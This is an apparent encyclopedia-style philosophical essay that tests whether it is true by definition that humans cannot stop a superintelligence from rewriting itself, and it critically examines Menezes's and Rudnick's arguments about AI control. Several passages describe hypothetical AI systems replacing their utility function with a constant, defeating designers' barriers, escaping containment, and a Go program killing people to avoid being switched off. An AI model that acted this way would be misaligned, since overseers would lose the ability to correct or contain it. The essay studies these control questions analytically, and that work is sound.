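# Is it true by definition that humans cannot stop a superintelligence from modifying itself?

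## What exactly is the claim, and what rests on it?

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Menezes then claims that "By definition, a human designer cannot prevent a superhuman intelligence from modifying itself", and adds that protective mechanisms make no difference. If the claim is true because of what the words mean, we can know it without examining any machine or safeguard, just as we can know that bachelors are unmarried without surveying them. If it is a claim about the world, it needs support.

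The claim belongs to a wider debate about the control problem, the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the problem, ranging from making machines that merely avoid doing nasty things to keeping strict human control over systems of any intelligence. Most proposed solutions involve either capability control, which limits what the machine can do, or motivational control, which shapes what it tries to do.

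Menezes's argument also depends on the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. A chess program's function might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a more exact version that gives the history of the agent's actions and observations a score between 0 and 1 at every step. The total is the score at step one, plus γ times the score at step two, plus γ² times the score at step three, and so on, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that makes earlier scores count for more than later ones. The agent is a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far.

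### Menezes's argument, step by step

1. Intelligence is the ability to maximise some utility function.
2. People could arrive at an artificial superintelligence by designing it or by setting up an artificial process of evolution. A designer gives a designed system an explicit utility function from outside. An evolved system has an implicit one, which always comes down to persisting through time.
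3. Even in a designed system, either the utility function or the means of consulting it has to sit inside the program that implements the agent.
4. A superintelligence will discover that it could try to change the function.
5. The designer may add a mechanism to protect the function, but by definition the superintelligence can find a way to defeat it that no human designer can think of.
6. The best move is then to replace the function with a constant, set to infinity, because no amount of work on the original task could score higher.
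7. So a designed superintelligence ends up inert. An evolved one stays active, since the process around it keeps selecting for persistence, and it is dangerous to humans for that reason.

Menezes offers some support for most of these steps. Step 2 rests on a comparison with biology, step 3 on a remark about where the code has to be located, and step 6 on a worked example with a sliding-block puzzle. Step 4 is a stated assumption, and a fairly mild one, since a machine that much better than people at nearly everything would presumably notice how it works. Step 5 rests only on the phrase "by definition". Menezes comes closest to giving a reason when calling it clear that nobody can both create a superintelligence and isolate a system from it, but this restates step 5.

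The phrase "by definition" occurs four times in the paper and does not always introduce the same claim. In the abstract, it covers the designer's inability to prevent self-modification. In the body, Menezes writes that "we have to assume that, by definition," the machine can defeat the protection, although something true by definition does not need to be assumed. A little later, the machine can by definition change its function using methods that a human intelligence cannot envision. This version takes for granted that some method exists and adds only that people could not foresee it. Finally, when Menezes classifies the types of intelligent system, superhuman intelligences are by definition able to escape "any artificial constraints created by human designers". This last claim is far broader than the one in the abstract, since a machine might get past a locked utility function but not a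 sealed building, or the reverse.

Several of the paper's conclusions depend on step 5. If a designer could build one barrier that held, the superintelligence behind it would keep maximising its original utility function, and step 7 would not apply to it. It could then remain a "paperclip maximizer" indefinitely, like Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips and which converts the solar system into them. Menezes regards such dangers as temporary, confined to machines below a "protection limit", the level of intelligence that suffices to defeat the best human safeguard. Menezes also calls mechanisms against self-modification of the utility function ultimately futile, and therefore recommends directing scientific effort towards understanding consciousness and the dynamics of evolutionary systems. This practical advice would lose its support if the mechanisms might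 work. The conclusion that nobody can control an evolved superintelligence would weaken too, since it relies on the widest of the four versions of the claim, which covers any constraint whatever.

The paper's contrast between designed and evolved systems does not depend on step 5, and neither does its warning against assuming that every intelligent system has a drive to preserve itself. Menezes also concludes, paradoxically, that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because the machine then has longer to start an evolutionary process of its own. That conclusion seems to need only the premise that protection delays self-modification. It would hold at least as well for a barrier that lasted forever as for one that eventually failed.

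Step 5 alone also doesn't show that the machine would become inert. The machine would need a reason to rewrite its utility function. Step 6 covers this, and Everitt and colleagues reach a different answer there for some kinds of agent. Menezes says the whole argument holds unless there is something fundamental about conscious entities that utility maximisation cannot explain.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had put the point this way in 2005, before Menezes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quote his claim that "[b]y definition" intelligent entities have the cleverness to overcome such barriers easily. Yampolskiy uses another of Kurzweil's sentences as an epigraph, to the effect that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, quotes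 a third, that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". Rudnick agrees with it but complains that Kurzweil hasn't explained why. The thought also seems to be common outside print. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) lists it among the top three initial reactions to the idea of a friendly AI: people tell Yudkowsky that if the machine can modify its own source code, it will just remove any constraints. There may well be some truth in a thought that so many people have independently, though its being common doesn't prove it. These people may also not all have the same claim in mind, because both halves of it are ambiguous.

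### What counts as "modifying itself"

In the loosest sense, every system that learns modifies itself, because new experience changes its learned parameters and therefore its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as self-modification, because a policy in their model takes the whole history as its input. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps revising its estimate of each action's value, therefore follows the same policy throughout, even though its response to a given situation changes as the history grows. Learning of this kind is part of what the original program was written to do.

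Editing the program is a different kind of change. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, can rewrite any part of its own source code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues also count a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its own computer by running into a rock, so for them a modification need not be clever or deliberate. Menezes doesn't restrict the means either. The machine might alter its program directly or use social engineering, manipulating people into making the change.

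A system might also modify its goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Every position on the board is then as good as a win, and the agent only has to make sure nobody changes the function back.

Changes of program and changes of goal are hard to separate. For any policy, one can define a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for that function, so a rewritten goal could produce any new behavior that a rewritten program could. Everitt and colleagues give this construction for the standard setting, in which agents cannot modify themselves. They also identify one type of agent for which the difference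 matters a good deal, the type that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. But it makes sense to treat the two together when asking what a designer can block, because sealing off the goals while leaving the rest of the program open would achieve very little.

A machine might also leave itself unchanged and build another machine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky recount the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 hypothesis that an AI that understands its own design could redesign itself or create a more intelligent successor, which could then do the same. Successfully preventing the first machine from changing its own code might therefore leave its makers no better off.

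*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) adds three items to the list of things a system might change: its memories, the evaluators it uses to judge its own changes, and its model of itself. Perrier also observes that in most cases one part of a system modifies another while some structure stays fixed during the change, so "modifying itself" seldom means modifying all of itself. Menezes's argument requires only that the system modify its utility function.

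On some of these meanings, the claim is true but trivial. If learning counts as self-modification, no designer can prevent a learning system from modifying itself, because a system that cannot modify itself is not learning. The claim is similarly trivial for a "seed AI", a system built to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent. Rudnick correctly remarks that a seed AI can by definition modify any part of itself, but its makers gave it that ability on purpose, and the definition doesn't settle whether they could have built a superintelligence without it.

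### What "cannot prevent" means

The claim that designers cannot prevent a change may mean that no barrier will hold. A barrier is anything a designer puts in place to make the change impossible, such as write-protected memory or a separate, guarded computer that stores the utility function. Menezes's discussion of protection mechanisms and ways to defeat them fits this reading best.

Or the person may mean that no design can remove the machine's wish to change itself. One can reject this claim and still accept the one about barriers. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, replied that Kurzweil's statement about greater intelligence fails if designers make that intelligence so that it does not want to get around the protections. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that even a machine with unhindered access to its own source code need not want to rewrite itself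 into something hostile. Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to self-modify, so they regard removing the wish as the more robust solution.

On a more cautious reading, the claim is that nobody can guarantee that the machine will stay as it is. Yampolskiy takes this kind of view, and thinks people can at best hope for AI that is safer but never wholly safe. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, likewise argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines complete control as full predictability of the system's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. Much ordinary engineering would fail to meet that standard, but some programs do meet it, so the reading is not quite empty. Yampolskiy allows, for example, that people can verify a static tic-tac-toe program at the level of its source code and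 control it fully. Still, this reading is much weaker than the claim about barriers, because a barrier may hold even if nobody could have proved beforehand that it would.

Menezes does not keep to one reading. The paper's closing paragraph includes attempts to encode ethical concerns into the utility function among the futile mechanisms. These attempts try to set the machine's goals rather than put up a barrier, so the ability to defeat barriers is irrelevant to them, and any case against them has to come from step 6.

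The version of the claim worth testing, called "the premise" below, is that no barrier a human designer puts in place will stop a superintelligence from changing its own goals or program. Suppose a designer burns the utility function into read-only hardware. According to the premise, the machine can get around that and anything else the designer might have tried, and the same is true for every other designer and every other superintelligence. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that the related claim that friendly AI is impossible covers every approach anyone will ever think up, so a single counterexample would refute it. The same reasoning applies to the premise. A machine whose goals stayed locked would be a counterexample even if it built a dangerous successor, but a machine that could rewrite its goals and never did would not.

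## Does the definition of superintelligence entail the claim?

If the premise is true by definition, a superintelligence that cannot get past a human designer's barrier is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. So we can test the premise by describing such a machine and checking whether the description conflicts with what people mean by "superintelligence".

### What it takes to be true by definition

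Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true by definition and synthetic if its truth also depends on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence and "Ophthalmologists are rich" as an example of a synthetic one. "A superintelligence outperforms people at most mental tasks" is clearly analytic, but "No human barrier can hold a superintelligence" might be either.

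The kind of definition matters. A descriptive definition reports how people already use a word, and it is a bad one if it doesn't fit that use. A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning, regardless of how people used it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates stipulation with the invented word "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. This stipulation makes it certain that any raimex is rational, but not that any raimexes exist.

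A sentence can also be true in every possible case without being true by definition. On a widely held view, water could not have been anything other than H₂O, but chemists had to discover this because the ordinary meaning of "water" doesn't include it. Similarly, every possible superintelligence might be able to get past every human barrier, but someone would have to discover this because it doesn't follow from the definition.

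The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that any sentence is true by meaning alone. Russell (2014), in *Quine on the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, reconstructs two arguments from Quine's 1951 paper "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". The first is that attempts to define "analytic" are circular. We might say that a sentence is analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, and that two expressions are synonyms if we can exchange them after the word "necessarily" without turning a truth into a falsehood. But the empiricists whom Quine was addressing explained necessity as analyticity, so they would be defining "analytic" in terms of itself. The second argument is that we can test only whole theories against experience, never single sentences. A scientist can hold on to any sentence by changing enough of the others, and may have good reason to give up any sentence, even a law of logic.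 There is then no special class of sentences that stay true come what may. Russell is inclined to think that all the premises of the second argument are false, but many philosophers now share Quine's conclusion.

Quine's doubts don't help the premise. If nothing is true by definition, the premise needs support like any other claim. But Menezes relies on a stated definition of "superintelligence", so we can still replace the word with its definition and see what follows logically. Quine accepted this much, writing that when someone introduces a word as an abbreviation, we have "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition".

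He denied that such abbreviations create new truths. Russell gives an example from physics. Suppose physicists discover by experiment that F = ma, and someone then introduces G as another symbol for F. G = ma is now true, but only because F = ma was already true.

### From "better than every human" to "defeats every barrier"

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Under this definition, the premise becomes that no barrier designed by humans can hold such an intellect. But the definition only compares the machine with people and doesn't mention whether barriers can hold it.

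Let S(a, m) be the chance that agent a defeats barrier m. It is 0 if the barrier is certain to hold and 1 if it is certain to fail. We can be generous and read "better than every human" as covering each barrier separately:

S(a, m) ≥ S(h, m) for every human h and every barrier m.

The premise requires at least this:

S(a, m) > 0 for every barrier m that a human designer could build.

The requirement doesn't follow. If no human has any chance of overcoming some barrier, then S(h, m) = 0 for every h, and the first line implies only that S(a, m) is at least 0, which is true of any chance.

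The word "greatly" doesn't make the claim follow from the definition either. Suppose there are three barriers, and the best human's chances of defeating them are 0.3, 0.05 and 0. A machine whose chances are 0.99, 0.9 and 0 greatly exceeds any person at defeating barriers, but the third barrier still stops it.

Strictly, a chance above zero is not enough for the premise, since a barrier that the machine has a 1 per cent chance of defeating will probably hold. Menezes says it is only a matter of time before the machine can alter its utility function. Time does help if the chance of success is above zero and stays the same at each attempt. If each attempt is independent and has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is over 99 per cent. But designers may learn from failed attempts and repair the weak points.

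Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a simple case of this. Either player can guarantee at least a draw, and most people can learn how in an afternoon. If the barrier is a person who has learned this, and defeating it means winning the game, then S(a, m) is 0 for a child, a chess grandmaster and a superintelligence. We wouldn't call the superintelligence any less intelligent because of this, and Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for such exceptions.

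Logicians call a case like this a countermodel, a situation in which the premises of an inference are true and its conclusion is false. One countermodel is enough to show that an inference is invalid. It doesn't show that the barriers around a real machine would resemble noughts and crosses. A real machine might distract its opponent or bribe the referee, and whether such tricks are possible depends on the particular barrier.

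Bostrom's definition compares people and machines at the same activity, but here people build barriers and the machine tries to break them. The machine may be far better than people at both building and breaking barriers, but that doesn't settle whether its best attempt at breaking would succeed against the best barrier people can build. I suspect the inference is tempting because it sounds like a contest between two minds, which the better mind ought to win. But setting an impossible task can take very little intelligence. For example, a schoolchild can ask for a fraction whose square is exactly 2, which no mathematician can produce because none exists.

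Bostrom also calls the definition noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented, in a passage that Müller and Cannon (2021) quote in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. A machine that runs a fixed program from read-only memory would therefore qualify if it performed well enough. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate competence with the capacity to learn, although the two are separable in both principle and practice. In his account, a large collection of AI services, some of which develop new services, could do superintelligent-level work, and adding a capability would not require any system to modify itself. If that account is coherent, calling a system superintelligent doesn't even imply that it learns, let alone that it can rewrite its goals.

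### An ultraintelligent machine under control

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is stronger than Bostrom's definition because it lacks the qualifier "virtually". If we read it literally, nothing could satisfy it, because noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity and no machine can far surpass a competent person at it. The premise would then be true of ultraintelligent machines only because there could be no such machines. Presumably Good meant activities in which there is room to do better. On that reading the definition is a comparison with people, like Bostrom's, and it leaves the same gap.

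Good argues from the definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Defeating safeguards is an intellectual activity too, but the same argument doesn't show that the machine could defeat any safeguard. By the time an ultraintelligent machine exists, people have managed to design one, so a far better designer should be able to improve on their work, provided that a better design is possible. If nobody has ever defeated a certain barrier, there is no human success to improve on. The definition then implies only that the machine is far better than people at the kind of intellectual work that defeating barriers involves.

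Good also said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out this condition, as an article on Gizmodo points out. If the meaning of "ultraintelligent" excluded human control, no ultraintelligent machine could meet the condition.

The condition bears more directly on control in general than on barriers, because a docile machine is a cooperative one. An earlier remark is more relevant to self-modification. Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it, and suggested "permitting the machine to improve itself", for example by becoming larger. Talk of permitting this makes little sense if nobody could prevent it. Good also thought it desirable that there eventually be only one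 of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control.

The way an author uses a word after defining it is good evidence of what the definition includes, though people sometimes contradict themselves without noticing. Good's remarks don't show that anyone could in fact control such a machine, because he may have been too optimistic.

### The highest scorer cannot change itself

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn that definition into a formula.

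In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. An environment could be a game of chess, a coin-guessing game or anything else whose probabilities a computer could calculate, as long as the rewards never add up to more than 1. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(π), is then

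Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Every extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth. A specialist therefore scores badly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and poorly in the rest, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

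If an environment rewards an agent only for getting past a certain barrier, and no sequence of actions gets past it, then every agent's expected reward there is 0 and the environment adds nothing to anyone's score. An agent could have the highest score possible and still fail there every time. Legg and Hutter report a theorem that the best agent's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this, but in this environment the optimum is 0.

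The weights in the formula are controversial. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's focus on performance in a wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to simplicity. The dispute makes no difference here, because a reward of zero contributes nothing under any weighting.

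The inequality above assumed that the machine does at least as well as every human against every barrier. This definition doesn't guarantee that, so in one respect it supports the premise even less. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note, and answering "No" loses it. After a few rounds, any intelligent player will say "Yes" every time. But in round 13, unknown to the players, the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say "No" and survive.

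Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions we would expect to succeed, and that these actions sometimes fail. A more intelligent agent can therefore do worse than a less intelligent one in a particular environment, even though it does better overall. It could also do worse against a particular barrier, and a designer might even build one to trap intelligent machines.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every environment in the model, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter describe it as a "super intelligent agent". But any agent in their model is a fixed function that takes the history so far and gives the next action (or a probability for each action). The agent affects the environment by sending symbols, none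 of which can change the function. It follows that the most intelligent agent in the model cannot modify itself, though Legg and Hutter don't draw attention to this. Müller and Cannon make a related point, that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions.

A counterexample to a claim about meaning only has to be coherent, and AIXI is a coherent description of something that is as intelligent as possible and cannot change its own program. Nobody could build AIXI, since no program can compute the quantity K. Its sharp boundary between agent and environment is also artificial, because a real computer is part of the world it acts on. Everitt and colleagues, for example, use a later kind of model in which an agent's actions can change the agent. These would be serious objections to a prediction about real machines based on AIXI, but they don't show that the description is incoherent.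 Anyone who wants to derive a contradiction, as Rudnick does for the control problem as a whole, will have to assume something beyond a definition of intelligence like AIXI's.

### The protection limit

Some of the premise's appeal may come from a more modest claim that resembles it. It is natural to think that for any barrier, however good, there could be a mind clever enough to defeat it. The two claims differ in structure:

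- For every barrier, there is some possible mind that defeats it.
- Every superintelligence defeats every barrier.

Even if every barrier has some mind that can defeat it, there may be no mind that can defeat every barrier. Suppose we number the possible minds 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of intelligence, and number the possible barriers the same way in order of strength. A mind defeats a barrier exactly when the mind's number is at least as high as the barrier's. Mind 1,000 then defeats barrier 1,000 but not barrier 1,001. The same is true at every number, so every barrier has a mind that defeats it, but no mind defeats them all. Logicians call the mistaken inference a quantifier shift, as when someone moves from "everyone has a mother" to "there is someone who is everyone's mother".

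The premise is somewhat more plausible because it covers only barriers that people can build. Suppose minds are numbered in order of intelligence, humans are at 100, and the best barrier they can build stops every mind below 500. Minds from 500 upwards can then defeat any barrier humans build, but minds 101 to 499 cannot defeat the best one, even though they are more intelligent than humans.

Menezes draws roughly this picture, using a scale of intelligence that marks the human level and, above it, the protection limit, which corresponds to number 500 here. Machines between the two points are more intelligent than people but cannot change their own utility functions. The scale therefore includes the machines that the premise seems to exclude, and it conflicts with the statement, in the same section of the paper, that superhuman intelligences can by definition escape any constraint that humans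 create.

Menezes could reply that the machines in between exceed human performance, but not *greatly*, so they aren't superintelligences in Bostrom's sense. This reply works only if "greatly" means "by enough to defeat every human barrier", which isn't part of Bostrom's definition. His "greatly" refers to distance from the human level, and a mind could be far above that level without being past the protection limit. If the best human barrier were number 1,000,000, mind 900,000 would be vastly more intelligent than any person and would still be stopped by it.

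By marking the protection limit on the scale, Menezes also assumes that it is finite, meaning that some level of intelligence is enough to defeat the best human safeguard. If people can build even one barrier that no intelligence can defeat, just as no opponent can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, then there is no such point to mark. The assumption may be true, but it concerns what people can build and what minds can do, and Menezes doesn't argue for it. The scale also requires that if one mind can defeat a barrier, every more intelligent mind can too, which the game with the banknotes gives some reason to doubt.

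### Making the claim true by stipulation

A defender of the premise could abandon Bostrom's definition and define a superintelligence as a mind that no human barrier can contain. This is acceptable as a stipulation, and it makes the premise certain in the same way that it is certain that raimexes are rational.

However, philosophers usually require stipulative definitions to be conservative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this means that a stipulation should not enable us to establish essentially new claims. For example, we cannot learn anything new about the moon by deciding what a word will mean. More exactly, if we can use the definition to prove a sentence that doesn't contain the new word, we must also be able to prove that sentence without the definition. The traditional account adds that we must be able to translate any sentence that contains the new word into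 one that doesn't.

Translated this way, the premise becomes "No human barrier can hold a mind that no human barrier can hold". This is true, but we learn nothing about the world from it.

Suppose a company is about to switch on a machine that outperforms its best scientists at everything they do, and wants to know whether its safeguards will stop the machine from rewriting its goals. The statement "The safeguards will not stop this machine" doesn't contain the word "superintelligence", so by the conservativeness rule the stipulation cannot help us prove it. We would first have to show that the machine is a superintelligence in the stipulated sense, which requires showing that no human barrier can stop it, and that is what the company wanted to know. The stipulation changes the question from "Can people stop a superintelligence from modifying itself?" to "Will anything that people build be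 a superintelligence?", which is just as factual.

The problem arises when someone uses both the stipulated meaning and Bostrom's. Suppose that a superintelligence is, by definition, anything that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and also, by definition, anything that no human barrier can hold. It follows that no human barrier can hold anything that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a substantial claim about minds and barriers that does not contain the word "superintelligence" and that we could not prove before. Either definition alone is harmless, but using both breaks the rule. Menezes's paper seems to follow this pattern, since it adopts Bostrom's definition in the introduction and later treats the ability to escape as part of the word's meaning.

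A stipulation can sometimes give us knowledge of a fact that might have been otherwise. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, we introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. We then know, without investigating, that Jack the Ripper committed them, if a single man did. Someone could similarly introduce "Houdini" as a name for the first machine to get past every barrier that people put around it. We would know in advance that Houdini will escape if there is ever such a machine, but not whether there will be one, which is what we wanted to know.

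The defender might instead recommend the new meaning as an improvement on the old one. Rudolf Carnap called this kind of definition an explication. It keeps some central uses of a term and changes others, and we judge it by how well it serves our purposes. The proposal seems to be a poor explication of "superintelligence". Whether a machine counted as superintelligent would depend on how good people are at building barriers, so the same program could stop qualifying if engineers got better at it. We also couldn't tell whether a machine qualified without knowing about every barrier that people could build. And it would make no sense to discuss how to confine a superintelligence, as many writers on capability control do, because anything that people could confine would not be one.

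### Two senses of "intelligence"

Critics have similarly charged other arguments about advanced AI with relying on two senses of one word. Müller and Cannon make this charge against the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. They reconstruct the argument as having two premises. The "singularity claim" is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They think the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Each premise is true in its own sense, but then the argument is invalid. If "intelligence" has the same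 sense throughout, they argue, at least one premise is false.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go-playing program of superhuman ability. According to the standard argument, the program can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because they see no reason why a program that can think about electricity supplies and bribes couldn't also question its goal.

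Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if it cares only about winning, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and it will correctly conclude that killing everyone doesn't have negative utility. Häggström finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, and so regards all intelligence as instrumental. Häggström allows that a superintelligence might abandon its original goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that learns them must act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

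I think Häggström has the stronger argument here, at least setting the moral reservation aside. But the premise about barriers doesn't follow on either side's view. An agent with instrumental intelligence finds the best available means to its end, and there may be no available means of getting past a particular barrier. An agent with general intelligence can also ask whether its end is worth pursuing, but asking this doesn't give it a way past the barrier. Müller and Cannon accept the singularity claim, and the reason they report for it, that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control, is an empirical claim about difficulty.

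Vinding's objection in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* applies more directly. It concerns how people use Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, a more intelligent agent is trivially better at achieving goals. But Vinding argues that people then go back to using "intelligence" for cognitive abilities, such as those that IQ tests measure, and assume that increasing these will equally increase the ability to achieve any goal.

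Vinding points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and we would have no more energy available. Many of our machines already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even clever engineers could double that only once or twice. Vinding compares the habit to a "motte and bailey", in which someone defends a safe claim when challenged and then returns to a bolder one.

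Something similar can happen with the premise. If "superintelligence" means vastly superior cognitive ability, a machine in a sealed vault can have it without being able to get out. If the word instead means a vastly superior ability to achieve goals in the machine's actual circumstances, a vault that works takes away much of that ability, and the machine may no longer count as a superintelligence. The premise then has no counterexamples, but only because a machine stops counting as soon as someone manages to hold it. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this by adding up performance over all environments, so an agent's score doesn't depend on where we put it. A machine could therefore keep a very high score for as long as the vault held.

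## Is controlling a superintelligence a logical contradiction?

Menezes asserts that superintelligences can by definition escape human constraints, but doesn't derive this from the definition. Rudnick tries to derive a broader conclusion from it, that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence, whatever that world's physics or engineers are like. If the derivation works, Menezes's premise follows, because a barrier against self-modification is one way of limiting what a machine can do.

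### Rudnick's ten steps

Rudnick's argument is a reductio ad absurdum, a proof that assumes the opposite of its conclusion and derives a contradiction. It has ten steps, which rest on three claims. Let I(a) be the intelligence of a, and let x be any superintelligence.

- **Premise 1:** I(x) > I(h) for every human h.
- **Premises 3 and 4:** If humans solve the control problem, then at least one human limits what x can do.
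- **Premise 5:** If y limits what x can do, then I(y) ≥ I(x).

Suppose that humans have solved the control problem. Then some human h limits what x can do, so I(h) ≥ I(x) by premise 5, but I(x) > I(h) by premise 1. These can't both be true, so humans have not solved the control problem. Since the argument uses only definitions, Rudnick concludes that they never could.

The reasoning is valid only with premise 5. Without it, the other premises allow a person with an intelligence of 100 to limit a machine with an intelligence of 10,000. For the conclusion to be a truth of logic, premise 5 also has to be true in every possible world. If it were true only because of how people and computers happen to be in ours, the conclusion would be a fact about our world.

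A defender could close some smaller gaps in the argument. Premise 4 moves from "humans" to "at least one human", but a safeguard might take ten thousand people to build, none of whom could have built it alone. The definition Rudnick takes from Bostrom compares the machine with the best *current* human minds, so it doesn't rule out equally intelligent people in the future. Defining a superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity put together, now and later, would fix both problems. And y presumably has to be an agent trying to control the machine, since otherwise even a locked door would have to be highly intelligent to confine a superintelligence.

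### Ants and fungi

Rudnick raises an objection to premise 5. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects ants and makes them leave the nest and bite onto a leaf or twig. The ants die there, and the fungus grows out of their bodies to infect other ants. The fungus controls the ant even though the ant is more intelligent.

Rudnick classes this as capability control, because a 2017 study found the fungus in the ants' muscles and not in their brains. More recent work makes that less certain. *Genomic comparative analysis of Ophiocordyceps unilateralis sensu lato* (2024) includes both damage to the jaw muscles and compounds that act on the nervous system among the suggested causes of the behaviour. *The First of Us* (2025) identifies a small protein fragment that the fungus probably secretes into the ant. The gene for it was about 350 times as active while infected ants were climbing as when the fungus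 grew in a laboratory medium. If such chemicals act on the ant's nervous system, the fungus may be changing something closer to what the ant wants, which would make this an example of motivational control too.

Rudnick accepts that the fungus refutes the general claim that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit an agent, and so restricts premise 5 to superintelligences. An ant isn't a superintelligence, so the fungus is no longer a counterexample. But there was no superintelligence to observe when Rudnick wrote, so nothing else anyone had observed could be a counterexample either. The same would be true of the claim that only people who own bicycles can limit a superintelligence, so the restriction needs a separate reason to support it.

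Rudnick admits that the reason is unknown, but suggests that limits may stop working above a certain level of intelligence unless an equal mind imposes them. The comparison is to consciousness, which seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power.

"Superintelligence" describes a gap between a machine and people, not an absolute level of intelligence. If a large enough gap makes control impossible, the ant is a reasonable test, because it exceeds the fungus at every cognitive task. We could rewrite the ten steps with ants in place of superintelligences and fungi in place of humans, and reach the false conclusion that the fungus cannot control the ants. If control instead becomes impossible above some absolute level, that level is much like Menezes's protection limit, and the definition doesn't specify it. We would have to study minds and barriers to find it, whereas Rudnick says that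 checking the argument requires no investigation of the world.

Rudnick also argues that even people can think of ways out of the capability controls proposed so far, such as keeping the machine offline at the bottom of the ocean, so a superintelligence will certainly find ways that we can't foresee. This is a good reason to distrust those controls, but it doesn't show that every possible control would fail. The role-played escape experiments that Rudnick cites don't show this either, and a logical truth wouldn't need experimental support.

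### The "fair" game of chess

Rudnick's main positive argument for premise 5 is an analogy with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human. Rudnick says a person can't beat it in a fair game but might beat it by cheating, for example by taking days over each move while the program gets minutes, or by getting help from an even more powerful computer. In Rudnick's analogy, controlling a superintelligence is like a game of chess played across the whole world, in which the only rules are the laws of physics. Neither side can break those laws, so the game is always fair and the more intelligent player wins.

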